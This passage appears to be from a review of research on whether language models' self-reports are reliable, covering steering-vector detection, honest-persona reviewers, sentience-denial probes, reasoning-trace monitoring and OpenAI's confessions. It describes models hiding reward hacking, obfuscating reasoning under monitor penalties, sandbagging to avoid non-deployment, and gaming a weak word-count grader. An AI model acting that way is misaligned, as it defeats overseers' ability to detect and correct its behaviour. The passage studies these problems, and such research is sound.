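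The skill extended to new words but not to new kinds of change. Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated vectors by ten other methods, scaled them to the same size, and tested whether Gemma could detect them. It detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 0% to 9% of the others. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to recognise particular directions rather than anomalies in general.

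The training partly explains this result. One training example in eight contained a random vector, and the model had to answer as if there were no injection. So it learned to say "no" to a real change in its activations, one the experimenters did not count as an injection. After this training, "no" means only that there was no vector of a familiar kind. The experiment gives no reason to expect better reports about states that arise without an injection, such as uncertainty.

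Training also had serious side effects. Gemma's score on a broad exam fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Using the trained weights at 90% strength kept detection at 100% and raised the scores to 58.0% and 33.2%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, even without steering, compared with 1% before.

Detecting a vector also did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of the models towards wrong answers, each gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often after training. This is partly because the untrained models often wrote garbled text under strong steering, which did not count as the intended answer. An operator can't assume that a model that can report interference is any less affected by it.

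### Training models to explain their computations

For states that nobody has induced, researchers can get the correct answers for training by measuring the network. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models this way to predict which texts activate a given direction in the network, how patching in activations from a different prompt changes an answer, and whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question changes the answer.

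The results for the second and third tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the model to explain, were as follows.

| Predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly right | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made Qwen better at reporting whether a hint had changed its answer, not just more likely to report a change. Before training, it predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the hints changed the answer. With training, a score that gives equal weight to changed and unchanged cases rose from 44 to 87 out of 100. The score could not have risen this way if false alarms had simply replaced the misses.

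Qwen's lead over Llama suggests privileged access, but the first task shows that such a lead depends on which other model is used for comparison. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features. On the same features, the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues attribute Llama 3's advantage over Qwen3 to the similarity between its activations and Llama 3.1's, so a closely related model may do as well as the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues, who asked about a broader range of changes to the prompt, found that the model itself had no advantage even over an unrelated one.

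The task also differs from noticing a state. The researchers inserted a feature's direction into the model's input, so the model had to describe in words a vector they had chosen. And training had changed the model that gave the explanation, while the correct answers described the original model.

In this first task, Llama was trained to describe isolated features, but it also gave useful descriptions of complete activation vectors, which were not among its training examples. Predictions based on these descriptions correlated at about 0.50 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 for Qwen's descriptions of the same vectors. However, Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so they did not test whether practice on one kind helps with another, which is the test that matters most to Perez and Long.

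The answers treated as correct in training are also only as accurate as the measurements they come from. Llama's descriptions were slightly better than the labels it had learned from at predicting when the features would activate. This is encouraging, but it also means the labels contained errors. Training on labels from a less accurate method could teach a model to repeat that method's mistakes confidently.

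### When a model has learned to deny

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tried to recover honest reports from a model that had learned to hide its behavior. The model, a reproduction of a test model designed by Anthropic, was a Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented flaws in how its answers were scored. For example, it might mention a country's population because it had learned that the scorer favored such details. Further training had taught it never to admit to exploiting these flaws.

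The researchers added an adapter called an "honest persona". The harness switches it on only after the model has finished its answer, so the persona can review the answer but not influence it. To create training examples, they prompted models to misbehave, for instance by flattering a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the example reviews, with access to answers produced both with and without the prompts to misbehave. None of these examples contained the invented flaws.

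| Reviewer | Flags exploiting answers | Flags clean answers | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to deny | 0% | 0% | undefined | 1 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% | 27 | 0.55 |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 4.7% | 21 | 0.04 |

The ordinary Llama model is a baseline for what a reviewer could detect from the text alone. The honest persona gave more false alarms, so its flags were slightly weaker evidence, but it missed so little that the lack of a flag was strong evidence of a clean answer. These figures are for the best of several configurations, and the researchers trained each one only once.

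Dietz and colleagues take the result as evidence that the persona uses knowledge unavailable to an outsider. It probably does, since its reviews often named the invented flaws. But that knowledge could be stored information about what the scorer liked, which the persona recognised in the text. The most accurate versions reread the answer with the adapter switched on, while versions that worked from the model's original activations either missed 22% of the exploiting answers or wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones. Having the persona review similar answers written by another model would help show whether it was reporting its own behaviour or recognising a familiar pattern.

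It is much harder to check whether models are right when they deny being conscious. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters whether they had subjective experiences, along with similar questions and their negations. Across 51 such questions, Qwen3-32B's average probability of answering "yes" was 0.97 for questions about humans and 0.12 for questions about itself.

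Kaiser and Enderby then looked for signs that the models represented a different answer internally. They trained a classifier on activations at the end of questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. A classifier might only learn to predict the word the model is about to output, so they included runs in which the model had to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. They also included questions about dangerous knowledge that they assumed the models had but would deny having, such as how to make weapons.

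This classifier's output matched Qwen's denials, giving an average probability of 0.07 that "yes" was the true answer for Qwen. That probability stayed below 0.25 when Qwen had to say "yes" to everything. The classifier's output contradicted Qwen's denials of knowing about fraud and hacking, but those questions resembled the training questions about weapons, so it may have been responding to the type of question.

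Two other kinds of classifier were easier to mislead. The instruction to say "yes" raised the probability from one of them from about 0.15 to 0.79. Kaiser and Enderby relied less on these two kinds, partly because they were also less accurate on questions with known answers.

Such a classifier can provide evidence against the possibility that the network represents "I am sentient" as true while the model outputs "no". It can't show that the network's representation is correct, because training may have shaped the representation along with the answer. For example, GPT-OSS-20B processes only text, but on questions about hearing, touch and other senses it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.56, and the classifier gave 0.63. The classifier therefore supported answers that were false about the model. The written reasoning suggests that models often took "you" to mean the user.

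The same limit applies to claims of consciousness. Kaiser and Enderby discuss a study by Berg and colleagues in which suppressing features linked to deception and role-play made a Llama model more likely to claim consciousness. Kaiser and Enderby point out that suppressing these features may have changed what the network represented as true, so the result doesn't show that the model had been lying before.

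### How rewarding a report can detach it from the state

If a grader rewards reports about a state it can't observe, training favours whatever reports score well, whether or not the state changes. Reasoning traces, the text some models write before answering, are an important case because people use them to monitor agents.

Suppose an agent cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs. Its trace mentions cheating in 90% of those runs and in 2% of the honest ones, so a mention is 45 times as likely in a cheating run as in an honest one. The developer then penalises the agent whenever its trace mentions cheating. The agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it. After training, it still cheats in 180 runs but mentions cheating in only 5% of them, and it still mentions cheating in 2% of honest runs. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 45 to 2.5. The number of traces that mention cheating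 has fallen from 196 to about 25, so the developer might believe the problem is nearly solved.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite an example of this risk, a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning led to obfuscated reasoning. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training rewards reasoning traces that the monitor does not flag.

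Developers can avoid this pressure by not grading the traces. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI blog post, describes reasoning traces as free from any pressure except to be useful for the task. But a trace can help a model solve a problem without describing everything that influenced the answer. Dietz and colleagues summarise a study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time. Training that rewarded outcomes did not raise this rate above 28%.

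Rewarding faithful reasoning traces directly is difficult because researchers have no single measure of faithfulness. They usually alter the reasoning, such as by inserting a mistake, and check how the answer changes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training on one such measure generally improved the score on that measure, but not always on the others. A higher score on the rewarded measure alone is therefore weak evidence that the trace describes the computation more accurately.

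### Rewarding honesty separately

A developer can also ask the model for a second report and reward that report only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession, and the scores for the answer and the confession don't affect each other. If the model cheats and then admits it, it can keep the reward for cheating and also earn one for the admission.

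The grader does not know for certain whether the model cheated, so the model could in principle deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier than deception. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. A confession that falsely denies the cheating might also succeed 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if this convinces the grader more than 50% of the time, an honest confession gets more reward on average than a lie.

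OpenAI tested the argument with a weak grader. The model had to write a letter with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader could not count words reliably. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the grader missed more and more of these failures. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence that reports can stay accurate during training even when the reward for the main answer encourages cheating.

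The word-count task is a favorable example for the argument, though, because a grader can easily check a confession that points to a particular sentence. A false claim to have followed every instruction is much harder to catch, since the grader would have to reassess the whole answer. OpenAI reports that most missed failures came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. Rewarding honesty does not give a model the information it would need to report these failures.

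In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of runs. That percentage includes runs where the model behaved well, so it doesn't show how often the model confessed when it misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of the time it misbehaved if it did so in half the runs, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version more often stated plainly that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. When the model had not misbehaved, its confessions changed little and were mostly correct, so the training does not seem to have caused many more false admissions.

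Results got worse on one test, in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Some models responded by deliberately answering questions wrongly. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. But the model's reason is the part that requires a self-report, since an outside observer can find the wrong answers by marking the test.

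Barak and colleagues note that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Reasoning traces sometimes reveal such problems without a question. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, monitors often did worse with confessions than with traces, although confessions helped in some cases.

They also suggest that a model might have an advantage in confessing because it can draw on the activations behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They have not yet tested this by comparing the model's reports on its own transcripts with its reports on another model's. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the model is inferring its confessions from the transcript alone, as any careful reader could.

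The rewards also have to stay separate. If a developer uses confessions to decide which misbehaviour to penalise in later training, admitting a failure has consequences. OpenAI's experiment did not test whether confessions would remain accurate under those conditions.
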